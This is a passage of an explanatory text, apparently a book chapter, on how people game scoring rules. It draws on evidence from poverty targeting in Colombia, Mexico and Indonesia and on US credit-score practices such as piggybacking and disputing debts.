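The rules were simpler than most real ones. They had at most three inputs, and the payment rose smoothly with the score, so there was no cutoff for people to cluster around. The researchers also chose targets for which the ordinary and robust rules differed noticeably, and they warn that these may be more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones. Some targets were themselves measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person sent in their first week. A robust rule's average advantage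 would probably be smaller for targets chosen without regard to gaming.

A server failure during the experiment wiped out one week of data, and until late January 2020 the software miscalculated differences in gaming ability. The researchers later recalculated the rules and found that the typical robust rule they had used achieved 90 per cent of the improvement that the corrected one would have.

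Many agencies lack the means to run an experiment with 1,557 people over 27 weeks, so the researchers also tried asking people to guess. They recruited 13 experts and 158 online workers, who got $2 each and a small bonus for accurate answers. The researchers typically told them how many texts a Kenyan sends in a normal week and asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents per text.

The guesses were a weak substitute for the measured costs, with a correlation of 0.30. Respondents' answers put the *c* of making a call at about 1.4 times that of sending a text, while in the experiment it was about 14 times. Even so, a rule built on the guesses would have cut the predicted error of the disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, about four-fifths of the improvement from measured costs. A rule built on the guesses gave no improvement for intelligence. The researchers never paid anyone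 by these rules, so both results come from their model.

A survey can also reveal loopholes that a cost estimate would miss. One online worker pointed out, unprompted, that a person earning 2 cents per second of a call could phone a friend and leave the line open all day.

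## Household poverty scores in Colombia, Mexico and Indonesia

Families who apply for a poverty benefit have far more to gain from gaming the system than the Kenyan volunteers did. When Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school, the payments came to about 26 per cent of the families' previous spending (Martinelli 2009, *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*).

Martinelli calls the model behind a proxy means test a *poverty regression*. Statisticians divide each surveyed household's spending by the poverty line and look for the weights that best reproduce the result:

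*log(spending ÷ poverty line) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …*

Each *x* is an input, such as family size, the household head's schooling or the floor material, and each *b* is a weight. A household with a total below zero counts as poor, because the logarithm is negative when spending is below the line.

Colombia has scored households since 1994 with Sisbén ("system of beneficiary selection"). The first version added up points for a family's long-term living conditions, giving a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The most common threshold for urban families was 47 (Camacho and Conover, 2010, *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*). Families at or below the threshold could get subsidised health insurance, the main benefit until 2002, and later also help with housing, schooling and food for the elderly.

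The table scores an invented family of five with the official points, which Camacho and Conover reprint in a web appendix.

| Component | What the family reports | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and social security | Main earner finished primary school, is self-employed and has no social security; the older members average four to five years of school | 6.4 | 30.6 |
| Housing | Brick walls, metal roof without a ceiling, cement floor, four appliances including a washing machine | 19.9 | 24.4 |
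| Household members | Three children, two earners, three rooms, income per head a fifth of the minimum wage | 4.3 | 27.6 |
| Utilities | Piped water, sewer, refuse collection | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Total | | 48.0 | 100 |

This family misses the threshold by about a point. If it hides the washing machine, its score falls to 46.4 or lower and it qualifies. Borrowing two small children from a neighbour would also work. With seven people in the house, income per head and the share of people who work would both drop into the lowest band, and the score would fall to 46.3. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombian families hiding belongings and borrowing and lending children, although interviewers asked for identity cards and birth certificates.

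Tricks like these help only families close to the threshold, because appliances are worth at most 4.7 points and brick walls are hard to hide from a visitor. A municipal official with access to the records, however, can change any answer for any number of families.

### A jump at exactly 47

The central government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the scores. Each municipality chose when to hold its interviews and processed the answers itself. Camacho and Conover studied the resulting records for about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003.

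At first, local politicians seem to have used the interviews to win votes. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

Some time after July 1997, the National Planning Department, which runs Sisbén, explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Before 1998 there was no consistent gap.

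This is bunching, which is good evidence of gaming because nothing about a family changes between 46.9 and 47.1 points except its right to benefits. In a large population, the number of families should rise or fall gradually across the threshold, so a sudden drop suggests that somebody who knew the threshold moved families' scores across it. Camacho and Conover measured the drop in each municipality by taking the share of interviews that scored up to three points below 47, subtracting the share that scored up to three points above, and dividing by three. If 12 per cent of interviews are just below and 6 per cent just above, the measure is 0.02. If nobody has moved any scores, it should be close to zero.

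Bunching reveals only gaming that puts scores just below the threshold. An official who copied one very poor household into the records a thousand times would create a cluster of scores elsewhere on the scale, not at 47. A jump also doesn't show who caused it.

Bunching can also mislead researchers, who often measure a programme's effect by comparing people just below a threshold with people just above it. This method assumes that chance decided who landed on which side. If a mayor's office decided, the people just below 47 may differ from the others in their political connections, which would make the comparison invalid.

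### Ruling out innocent causes

The formula itself does not seem to explain why more scores fall just below 47 than just above. Camacho and Conover counted about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and the number leading to each score rises smoothly to a peak of around 600 million at 50, with no break at 47.

The 1999 recession, when Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2 per cent, could also have lowered scores by making families poorer. Camacho and Conover therefore applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people's answers did not affect their benefits. None of the surveys has a jump at 47, and in 2003 the survey scores were clearly higher than the Sisbén scores. Each survey covered only about 9,000 to 20,000 urban households, so it could miss a small irregularity, but probably not a drop as sharp as the one in the Sisbén records.

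The evidence doesn't suggest that municipalities left their poorest areas until last or became better at finding poor people. Municipalities that interviewed later were not noticeably poorer, and apart from peaks around elections, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady. In one large municipality with a sharp jump, Camacho and Conover checked the 1993 population census and found that the blocks officials visited after 1998 had been no poorer than those they visited before. A recession or a change in the order of interviews would also shift all the scores downwards, rather than cut off the distribution at exactly 47 just after officials received the formula.

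### Why the evidence points to officials

A family would have needed the formula to score just below 47 on purpose, and the planning department had given the formula to officials. Camacho and Conover accept that some families lied, but several patterns in the records are hard to explain unless someone in the municipal office was involved.

Researchers first recalculated every score from the recorded answers. Most scores matched, so officials had rarely replaced a true total with a false one, and the false information was already in the answers. In eight municipalities, however, mostly after 1998, thousands of families had a recorded score of zero, which would require the worst possible answer to every question. Four municipalities in one region had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the threshold.

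The recalculation also revealed a weakness in the software, which required the person entering the data to type in that year's minimum wage. In 720 municipalities, some families' income points did not match the correct figure. The cause could be an honest mistake, but a clerk who typed in twice the real minimum wage would have halved every family's apparent income with a single entry. A family on 40 per cent of the minimum wage per head would have lost 2.7 points.

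Camacho and Conover then searched for copied questionnaires by looking for families whose four component scores exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the places and months where such matches were most common, which identified about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. Some of the matches may be genuine, because poor neighbours can honestly give similar answers. That explanation is very unlikely for one municipality, whose records show interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

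Camacho and Conover also compared the jump at 47 with how close each municipality's previous mayoral election had been, measured by the winner's lead over the runner-up, which averaged about 18 per cent of the votes. In the six months before the next election, the jump was larger by 0.18 standard deviations, a modest effect, where the previous race had been closer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between municipalities). They found no such link in the six months before that or in the same months of the previous year. Families want benefits all year round, so a pattern limited to the campaign season suggests that politicians were responsible. Jumps were also slightly smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers, but these associations are weak.

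Camacho and Conover explain the change after 1997 with a model of a mayor who can win votes by interviewing people before an election or by lowering the scores of people above the threshold. If *F* is the share of people whose true score is below the threshold, the mayor's best choices are:

*share of interviews held before the election = KF/η*

*share of high scores lowered = K(1 − F)/c*

*K* is larger when office is worth more to the mayor, when the benefit is worth more to voters, and when votes are easier to swing. *η* and *c* measure how quickly the costs of interviewing and of cheating rise. The second choice divided by the first is *(η/c) × (1 − F)/F*, which equals *η/c* when half the people are below the threshold. The formula lowered *c* by making cheating easier, so the model predicts that mayors would switch from interviews to false scores. In the records, the rush of interviews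 before elections disappears after 1998, just as the jump appears. Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's next candidate or run for another office.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that officials changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They found that officials lowered scores but did not raise them, so more people became eligible. Some of those people may have needed the help, but if officials chose them for their votes, the money probably did less good than it would have done for families truly below the threshold. In the published version of their paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the change after the formula's release "corrupt behavior".

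### A secret formula and 34 databases

The second version of Sisbén, introduced in 2003, had a new questionnaire and a formula that the government kept secret. The government also restricted interviews and new benefits before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still manipulated the second version, according to a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and two co-authors that Camacho and Conover cite.

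The planning department designed the fourth version, Sisbén IV, in 2016. According to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a report for the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, the department had noticed that the share of people scoring below 50 was growing even though measured poverty was falling. The department therefore added a prediction of each person's capacity to earn, which Lopez points out is different from checking what the person actually earns.

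Karisma asked the department how it had chosen the inputs and how it predicted income. The department refused to say, arguing that disclosure could endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country" because people might alter their recorded information, which would be fraud. The jump at 47 gives this argument some support. But the department had given the earlier formula to the officials who controlled the records, and the episode does not show what would have happened if families and newspapers had received it too.

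The department also planned to check people's answers against at least 34 public and private databases covering health, pensions, schooling, property, taxes and debts. Experian, a credit-reporting company and one of the private sources, agreed in 2018 to provide its own estimates of people's incomes. The agreement frees Experian from responsibility for the quality of the data.

In an early comparison with health and pension records, the department put 653,000 Sisbén records "under verification" because the people in them appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. It then ran a public campaign about the worst cases. Some of these mismatches probably have nothing to do with gaming, since a dead person can stay on a register because no relative reported the death.

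A 2017 decree sets out nine grounds for putting a record under verification. They include moving house without asking for a new interview, not reporting a change in circumstances, and any other inconsistency the department thinks relevant. The department tells the municipality, which is supposed to inform the person and then either remove the record or arrange a new interview. Programmes can then withdraw the person's benefits. The survey form warns that refusing to answer means exclusion from the register, and a false answer can lead to exclusion and legal action.

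Lopez argues that Sisbén has shifted from finding poor people to finding liars, and reports that some people refuse interviews because they fear their score will change. Karisma wants people to have a right to an explanation of their score. It also wants anyone whose record is being verified to be told why, which database prompted the check and how to appeal.

The demand for explanations seems the strongest part of this criticism. Unlike hiding the formula, a comparison with tax records will catch a false income whether the family or a clerk entered it. But the family loses the benefit either way, and if it cannot see its recorded answers, it cannot show that someone else changed them. Municipal governments, where most of the earlier manipulation took place, also decide what to do about suspicious records. Coverage in the databases is uneven too. In 2019, 47 per cent of working Colombians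 had informal jobs, and their earnings are much less likely to appear in pension or tax records than those of someone who had a formal contract for a few months. Automated checks on benefit claimants did much greater harm in Australia and the Netherlands.

Colombia is now replacing Sisbén. According to Función Pública's *Decreto 875 de 2024*, a 2023 law created a Universal Income Register (RUI) as the only instrument for choosing who gets social benefits. Officials had wanted information on the whole population, including people with the highest incomes. Slides from the planning department (DNP) describe a mix of official records and households' own declarations, and list the quality of the income sources as one difficulty.

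Bogotá began the change from Sisbén to the Registro Universal on 1 July 2026, with a system that compares data from 47 public bodies (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*). A public access point opened on 1 August (El Universal, 2026, *Sisbén evoluciona al RUI*), and the change was still under way in October (Ojeda, 2026, *Sisbén*, El Espectador). In December, El Espectador covered an Amnesty International analysis of why two large cash programmes miss many people who could receive them, and of the part that Sisbén's algorithm plays (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026, *Sisbén*). This criticism follows more than twenty years of measures against people who get in wrongly.

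### Lies in both directions in Mexico

In 2002 the Mexican programme Oportunidades opened offices in towns and cities where families could apply for its payments. Applicants had two months to come in and describe their homes and households. The programme calculated a poverty index from their answers and turned away those who seemed too well off. In the following weeks its staff visited the remaining applicants at home, checked their answers and made a final decision.

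The visits let the economists César Martinelli and Susan Parker compare what people had said with what was in their homes. Blattman quotes some of the figures in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of*.

| Good | Owners who denied having it | Good | Households without it that claimed to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Truck | 82% | Tap water | 32% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Gas stove | 29% |
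| Phone | 73% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Refrigerator | 12% |

The left side of the table shows ordinary misreporting. But the figures probably overstate how many owners lied, because staff visited only the families that had passed the first stage. Suppose 100 applicants own a car and half of them deny it. If all 50 who deny it pass, but only 10 of those who admit it do, staff will meet 60 car owners, of whom 50, or 83 per cent, will have lied. The percentages are also shares of owners, and probably few applicants to a poverty programme owned cars.

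The right side of the table shows people lying against their own interest, which Martinelli and Parker attribute to embarrassment. They estimated that the embarrassment of lacking a good grows in proportion to the share of households that own it. This explains the pattern in the table, since admitting to having no toilet is more shameful when nearly everyone else has one. Larger payments made people more likely to hide what they owned and less likely to claim what they lacked.

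Under the first Sisbén formula, a family that overstated its living conditions out of pride could lose its benefit. A family with a dirt floor, no toilet and water from a river would add 17.8 points to its score by claiming a cement floor, a sewer connection and piped water. That would raise a true score of 35 to almost 53, too high to qualify.

Martinelli is more worried about families claiming goods they lack than about families hiding goods they own. Staff can correct a hidden car when they visit, but a family that claimed too much at the office may never have had a visit, so nobody discovered that it should have qualified. The table also omits such families, so the true number of people who falsely claimed a toilet may be higher. A better formula cannot easily solve this, because the goods whose absence is the clearest sign of poverty are also the ones people are most ashamed to lack.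 Martinelli suggests allowing for both kinds of false answer when setting the weights, much as the robust rule in Kenya allowed for gaming.

### Televisions in Indonesia

Families can also avoid buying things that count against them, which would do more damage than lying. They might put off buying a phone that would help them earn money, or a toilet that would protect their health. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people in England and Scotland boarded up windows to avoid a window tax. If Indonesian households fully understood the country's proxy means test and responded to it, the test would act like a tax of about 15 per cent on their consumption.

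Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether this happens in Indonesia. Every three or four years the government sends interviewers to poorer households to decide who will get cash transfers, health insurance and other benefits. In 2015 they visited 25 million households, about 40 per cent of the population. The government agreed to vary two of the questions at random between provinces. One question was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the other was about either SIM cards or modern toilets. Ten provinces had the questions on rooms and SIM cards, and each of the other three combinations was used in eight provinces, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*.

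Before the interviews, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would help decide who got benefits. They did not reveal the formula, which only a few staff in Jakarta knew, so households could not know that it never used the added questions. Households also had reason to expect the same questions next time, since 26 of the 29 questions about possessions in the 2011 census reappeared in 2015.

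About six months later, in March 2016, a separate national survey asked almost 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15 per cent from a base of about 11 per cent. A year later the difference had gone. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect in either year.

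Banerjee and colleagues checked whether people had really gone without televisions by obtaining monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market. Sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent to explain the drop in reported ownership within six months, but they did not fall. The researchers could rule out a decline of more than about 4 per cent, and concluded that at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported ownership came from changes in what people told interviewers. The number of SIM cards did not change measurably either, although that estimate is less precise.

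Televisions probably stood out because they were easy to hide and, since few households had one, looked like a sign of wealth. An interviewer can count the rooms and see the toilet, but a family can put a television under a sheet. Banerjee and colleagues reconstructed the government's formula with the new items added, and found that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points. Denying one of the other items would have raised it by 3.5 to 7 points. Households seem to have guessed roughly which lie would help most without having seen the formula.

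Some households denied owning a television even though the survey had nothing to do with benefits and the agencies that award them cannot see individual answers. This matters because Indonesia calculates its poverty rates from this survey, and governments fit proxy means tests to household surveys of the same kind. If people who own televisions deny it, the next formula will underestimate how well television ownership distinguishes richer households from poorer ones, which is a small case of performative prediction.

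The experiment was limited because it added only two questions to a census that already recorded 34 characteristics of homes and possessions, so each household had little reason to change what it bought. The sales figures also end in December 2016, about 16 months after the census. Banerjee and colleagues warn that simple, visible rules may distort behaviour more, and give the example of the charity GiveDirectly, which at first chose households because they had a thatched roof.

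### Why the three results differ

| | Colombia | Mexico | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave false information | Mainly municipal officials | Applicants at an office | Households in a survey |
| What they knew | The formula and the threshold | That their answers would decide who qualified | The questions, but not the formula |
| How researchers found out | A jump at 47 and copied answers | Home visits | Differences between provinces |

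The theory of strategic classification usually assumes that each person bears the burden of changing their own inputs. A Colombian clerk who had learned the formula could lower thousands of scores with little more effort than it took to lower one, and the families didn't have to do anything. This helps explain how the manipulation could reach an estimated three million people. In Mexico and Indonesia, each household had to give false information itself, and in Mexico someone might visit to check.

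When households act for themselves, they seem to prefer lying about their possessions to going without them. A family that denies owning a television can keep using it, instead of doing without one for years. The Indonesian sales figures are consistent with this, but they cover only a single item and a secret formula.

Only people who know where the threshold is can aim just below it. A Mexican applicant who denied owning a car could not tell how many points the lie was worth, so the scores of people who lied this way would spread across the scale instead of bunching below the threshold. When the formula is secret, a lack of bunching therefore does not show that families are telling the truth.

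Each method of detection would also have missed much of what the others found. A home visit before data entry could not have caught a Colombian clerk who changed the answers afterwards. The Indonesian comparison measures only the effect of the added questions, so it would not detect families hiding motorbikes in every province. Only the Mexican study checked answers against an independent look inside each home, so only it could detect people claiming goods they lacked. Families in Colombia and Indonesia may also have claimed such goods out of embarrassment and lost benefits as a result.

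Colombia's new register will change the easiest way to cheat. Hiding a washing machine won't help a family if benefits depend on income taken from official records, and data from 47 public bodies may contradict an answer that a clerk has altered. But a worker can still ask an employer to pay in cash. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Colombia as evidence that targeted benefits can influence whether people work formally or informally. Besides hiding income, a worker who switches to cash pay gives up a formal job and the pension contributions that come with it.

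## Credit scores in the United States

Every month, tens of thousands of firms tell three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, how much people owe and whether they have paid. These *credit bureaus* hold files on about nine in ten American adults, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024). A file lists a person's loans, balances, payments, applications for credit, bankruptcies and debts in collection. To improve it, borrowers have to change what a lender reports or get a bureau to remove an entry, whereas applicants in Mexico could give an interviewer a false answer.

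A *credit score* predicts from the file whether someone will fall seriously behind on a debt, usually by 90 days or more. The best known, the Fair Isaac Corporation's FICO score, runs from 300 to 850. A few points matter most near the thresholds that separate "subprime" borrowers from "near-prime" and "prime" ones, who get more loans at lower interest rates.

### What borrowers know about the formula

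*Credit Scores* (2024) reports that Fair Isaac keeps its formula secret but publishes five factors and their approximate weights. The table lists these weights, with examples of changes that make someone a safer borrower and changes that only make their credit file look better.

| Factor | Weight | Real change | Cosmetic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Paying on time | Getting a true late payment removed |
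| Amounts owed | 30% | Paying off debt | Lowering a balance for a few days |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Years of borrowing and repaying | Joining someone else's old account |
| Credit mix | 10% | Learning to manage different kinds of loan | Opening an account for the points |
| New credit | 10% | Applying for fewer loans | Getting a true application removed |

Consumers have a legal right to learn the main factors behind their scores, according to *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019). The scores cannot use facts missing from the credit report, such as salary, occupation or employer.

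*Credit Scores* also presents its own model of default, in which amounts owed account for 50 per cent of the variation in predicted risk and length of history for only 9 per cent. People can change the amount they owe faster than any other factor, sometimes within a day. A lender that chose its weights only to fit past defaults might therefore rely more on an input that is easy to manipulate, much as the ordinary rules in the Kenyan experiment relied on text messages. Fair Isaac gives amounts owed a lower weight, but it may have reasons other than preventing manipulation.

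### Renting someone else's history

A cardholder can add an *authorised user*, who can use the card without being liable for the debt. The card's whole history then appears in that person's credit file, including the years before they joined. *Piggybacking* means joining an account only to get a better credit score.

The practice grew out of a rule against discrimination. In the early 1970s, many married women could not get credit because lenders reported couples' accounts in the husband's name alone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve implemented it through Regulation B. The regulation requires lenders to report an account for both spouses if one is an authorised user on the other's account. Lenders must also consider such accounts when they judge an applicant's credit history, if the information is available.

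Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, explain why this rule protects strangers as well as spouses. Lenders generally report all authorised users without saying which are married to the cardholder, so a score's designer can't tell a wife of 30 years from a customer who paid to join the account last week. A score that left out the customer would have to leave out the wife too. Lenders could solve part of the problem by marking spouses in their reports, but a score that counted only spouses would exclude unmarried partners who run a household together.

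Around 2007, companies began to sell places as authorised users on other people's credit cards. The buyer pays a fee, part of which goes to the cardholder, and never receives the card or its number. In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. After objections that this would harm spouses, the company restored the accounts in 2008 and said it had found a way to limit the benefit of buying a place. Avery and colleagues describe the revised score as giving such accounts less weight. The trade continued, and *Authorized User Marketplaces* (Blumenfeld, 2019) described applicants with artificially high scores who had bought places through credit-repair services. Blumenfeld co-founded SentiLink, which sells fraud detection and so has an interest in the problem.

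### Who gains from piggybacking

Avery and colleagues used a national sample of credit records from June 2003. They did not have Fair Isaac's formula, so they scored the records with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial scores. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, so a ten-point gain means passing a tenth of the population.

Researchers added one imaginary account to each of 232,467 credit files. The account had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. It dated from March 1987, when a 20-year-old in the sample would have been three or four. The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose own oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average score of 37.9. People with more than ten accounts gained 3.5 points.

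More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. Among subprime borrowers with at least two recent late payments, however, only 7.9 per cent moved up. A borrowed history doesn't remove late payments already in a file, so it helps most when the file contains little else. The companies that sold places marketed them to people with poor credit histories, so many of their customers probably got little for their money.

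Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account to estimate the largest possible gain. A real account may help less, and if the cardholder stops paying, it can lower the score of the person added to the card. The loan marketplace LendingTree looked at about 5,000 credit reports of people who scored between 620 and 659, and also warned that joining a card does not guarantee a higher score.

The obvious remedy is to leave authorised-user accounts out of the score. Avery and colleagues tested this by refitting their model without them. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 100 (perfect separation), the model scored 57.1 with the accounts and 57.0 without them at separating people who later paid from people who did not. The accounts improved predictions more for people with short credit histories, perhaps because someone who shares a card with a reliable payer often shares a household budget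 too.

The records date from 2003, four years before the trade in authorised-user places emerged, so most of the authorised users in them were probably spouses, children and other relatives. The predictive value that Avery and colleagues measured therefore applies to family accounts, and could shrink if many people bought places on strangers' accounts.

### Parents who add their children

Newer evidence suggests that family accounts can also mislead lenders. Money (2026) reported on a study by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They used 16 years of credit records to compare young adults who had been authorised users on relatives' cards with others of the same age, and then followed their borrowing and repayment.

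Being an authorised user on a family member's card raised credit scores by about 30 points on average, with gains of 22 to 42 points depending on how long the person had been on the card. Authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimated that a 30-point advantage would save about $13,265 in interest on a $350,000 mortgage over 30 years.

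The researchers also compared authorised users with people who started with the same score but had earned it on their own. The authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Their scores later fell to a more accurate level, but by then many already had their loans.

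In the study, authorised users had more arrears than other people with the same score. Easier borrowing probably doesn't explain the difference, because people with the same score should get similar offers. The difference appeared even though parents with good credit might be expected to help a child who falls behind.

Avery and colleagues found that authorized-user accounts help to predict repayment, but a parent's card can still raise a child's score by too much. The reasonable response is to give these accounts less weight, as Kaur and colleagues recommend for diagnoses that insurers inflate. Fair Isaac did this in 2008, but lenders use several versions of its score, and the remaining weight may still be too high.

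Many parents who add a teenager to a credit card as an authorised user are not trying to deceive anyone. Some want the child to learn how a card works, and others know that it can raise the child's credit score. The bureau receives the same record in both cases, so a lender can't tell the motive from it. *Money* reported that about 16 per cent of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

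Not every family has a good card to share. In Avery and colleagues' sample, 39.5 per cent of white people were authorised users on at least one account, compared with 19.9 per cent of Black people. In the simulation, though, Black people gained more from the added account than white people did (7.5 points against 5.5). *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, a law review article, counts accounts managed by a relative among the privileges that help people start a credit history. A Federal Reserve (2022) analysis found a similar pattern for co-signed cards, which differ from authorised-user accounts in that the co-signer is liable for the debt. Young people who started with a co-signed card had parents with higher scores and lived in richer areas than those who started with a card of their own.

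Piggybacking explains only a small part of the gaps in credit scores between groups. Avery and colleagues found that authorised-user accounts changed the average score of every racial group by about a point or less. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) traced the large gaps by race, class and hometown mainly to late payments in early adulthood. Banning piggybacking would remove an advantage that some families have, but would not do much to help young people who fall behind on payments because they have little money.

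### Claiming that a true debt was fraud

Someone who has defaulted can also try to get the debt removed from their credit file, for example by falsely claiming that a thief borrowed the money. This misreporting works because the law gives real victims of identity theft a quick remedy.

In 2003 Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to let victims of identity theft have fraudulent entries blocked from their credit reports. A victim sends the credit bureau an identity-theft report, proof of identity and a list of the fraudulent entries. The bureau normally has four business days to block those entries so that lenders no longer see them. It can refuse or reverse a block if it reasonably concludes that the claim was false. Lying in the identity-theft report is a crime. Under a separate procedure for ordinary errors, the bureau has to remove an entry if a consumer disputes it and the lender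 can't verify it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects identity-theft complaints and produces the reports that victims send to credit bureaus. In 2021 its Inspector General warned about a growing number of potentially fraudulent complaints, according to a summary by CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, which has an interest in the subject. Some people lied to avoid paying for purchases, and others to "sell bogus credit repair services to unwitting consumers". Patterns in the complaints from the first half of 2021 led the FTC to suspect that people were using the system fraudulently.

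Most figures on the scale of the problem come from companies that sell protection against it. TransUnion, whose *What is credit washing?* advertises one such product, reports that removals of written-off debts at consumers' request were 504 per cent higher in August 2025 than in January 2024. Removals based on claims of human trafficking, which have their own legal protection, rose by 9,221 per cent between December 2023 and December 2024. TransUnion gives no number of cases for either, and increases this large can start from a very small base.

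TransUnion also reports that lenders start 97 per cent of all removals of written-off debts. Some do so as part of a settlement with the borrower, and others because they didn't answer a dispute in time. TransUnion says nearly $10 billion in written-off losses disappeared from reports in 2024. If consumers' requests made up 3 per cent of that sum, they would account for about $300 million, including requests from honest victims. False claims may therefore be a small part of the missing information, although the bureaus' warnings emphasise them.

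According to another TransUnion figure, lenders soon wrote off 31 per cent of accounts opened after a removal based on alleged identity fraud, compared with 6 per cent for people with no removals. A gap that large is hard to explain if nearly all the fraud claims were true, so the removed debts seem to have been real. But the comparison exaggerates how much risk the removal itself hides, because most people with no removals have probably never had a written-off debt. A better comparison would be with people whose written-off debts stayed in their files.

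### Credit-repair firms and the dispute system

The credit-repair firms advertising beside Money's article charged between $69 and $149 a month, and one offered unlimited disputes with all three bureaus. Such firms have real errors to correct. An FTC study found that one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report, and that one in 20 had an error serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for it, according to *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The NCLC campaigns for borrowers, so it isn't neutral either.

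According to NCLC, credit bureaus reduce a dispute to a two- or three-digit code, send the code to the lender with whatever the consumer supplied, and accept the lender's answer. A true debt can disappear from a credit report if the lender doesn't reply in time, so a firm that sends many disputes will win some of them whatever their merits. Bureaus also keep false debts on reports when lenders wrongly confirm them, even if the victim has a police report or a court judgment.

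In a Florida case that NCLC cites, the bureau and the card company refused to remove the debt even though the thief had pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, and the court sided with them. Some courts have accepted that a bureau doesn't have to resolve a dispute that raises a legal question, such as who owes a debt. NCLC argues that this puts the burden of proof on victims, although the law requires bureaus to delete anything they can't verify.

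Consumers filed about five million complaints against the credit bureaus with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. The total is evidence of widespread frustration, but it can't be used to count the victims the bureaus wrongly refused, because people whose false claims were rejected can complain too.

Whether bureaus should check claims more strictly depends on how many are false. Suppose a stricter check rejects 80 per cent of false claims but also 10 per cent of claims from real victims. If 100 of every 1,000 claims are false, the check rejects 80 of them, along with 90 from real victims. If 500 are false, it rejects 400 of them, along with 50 from real victims. TransUnion's percentages do not show which case is closer to the truth.

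### What happened to people who reported fraud

*Financial Fraud Through the Lens of Extended Fraud Alerts* (Blascak, Cheney and colleagues, 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has better evidence on people who report identity theft, though from an earlier period. It covers 50,103 people who placed an extended fraud alert on their credit file between 2008 and 2013. The alert lasts seven years and requires lenders to contact the person before opening a new account in their name. To get one, a person has to submit a police report or an identity-theft report with details of the accounts involved.

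In the three months before the alert, the files showed more applications for credit, more new cards and more temporary changes of address, as expected if thieves were having cards sent to themselves. Scores fell by an average of 2.5 points. After the alert, they rose by about 11 points, and the improvement lasted up to five years. The share of people with prime scores rose by about five percentage points.

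Scores that fell 2.5 points and then rose 11 could be a sign of gaming, because people who used the alert to remove true debts would also end up with better scores. But people who hide true debts should later default more often than their new scores predict. Blascak and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found borrowers were more likely to default on credit they obtained after a bankruptcy disappeared from their file. The people with fraud alerts borrowed more for cars and homes, yet repaid at least as well as before the fraud.

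Blascak and colleagues suggest that the fraud led people to look more closely at their credit reports. Each person received a free copy when they placed the alert, and many may have found old errors unrelated to the theft. That explanation fits the evidence well for 2008 to 2013, but it can't establish what happened after the increase that TransUnion describes. People willing to supply detailed evidence of a theft may also be more honest than those who use other kinds of dispute.

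Most people in this group seem to have been real victims, and correcting their files made their scores more accurate. Stricter checks would put those corrections at risk. Lenders could catch many false claims with records that victims don't have to provide, for example by checking whether a card went to the customer's long-standing address and whether the customer made payments on it before the alleged theft.

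### Paying down a card before the balance counts

Most people who try to raise their scores follow advice from banks, newspapers and the bureaus, and falsify nothing. Much of this advice concerns credit card balances. Card companies typically report a balance once a month, and older scores use only the latest one. A person's score can therefore depend on whether they paid the bill a few days before or after the card company reported the balance.

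Suppose four borrowers each have a $5,000 limit and a reported balance of $2,000, and each lowers the balance to $200 before applying for a mortgage.

- One always pays the full bill and has simply paid it a week early.
- Another has paid off an old debt from wages and will not run it up again.
- Another has borrowed $1,800 from a brother and will return it after the mortgage comes through.
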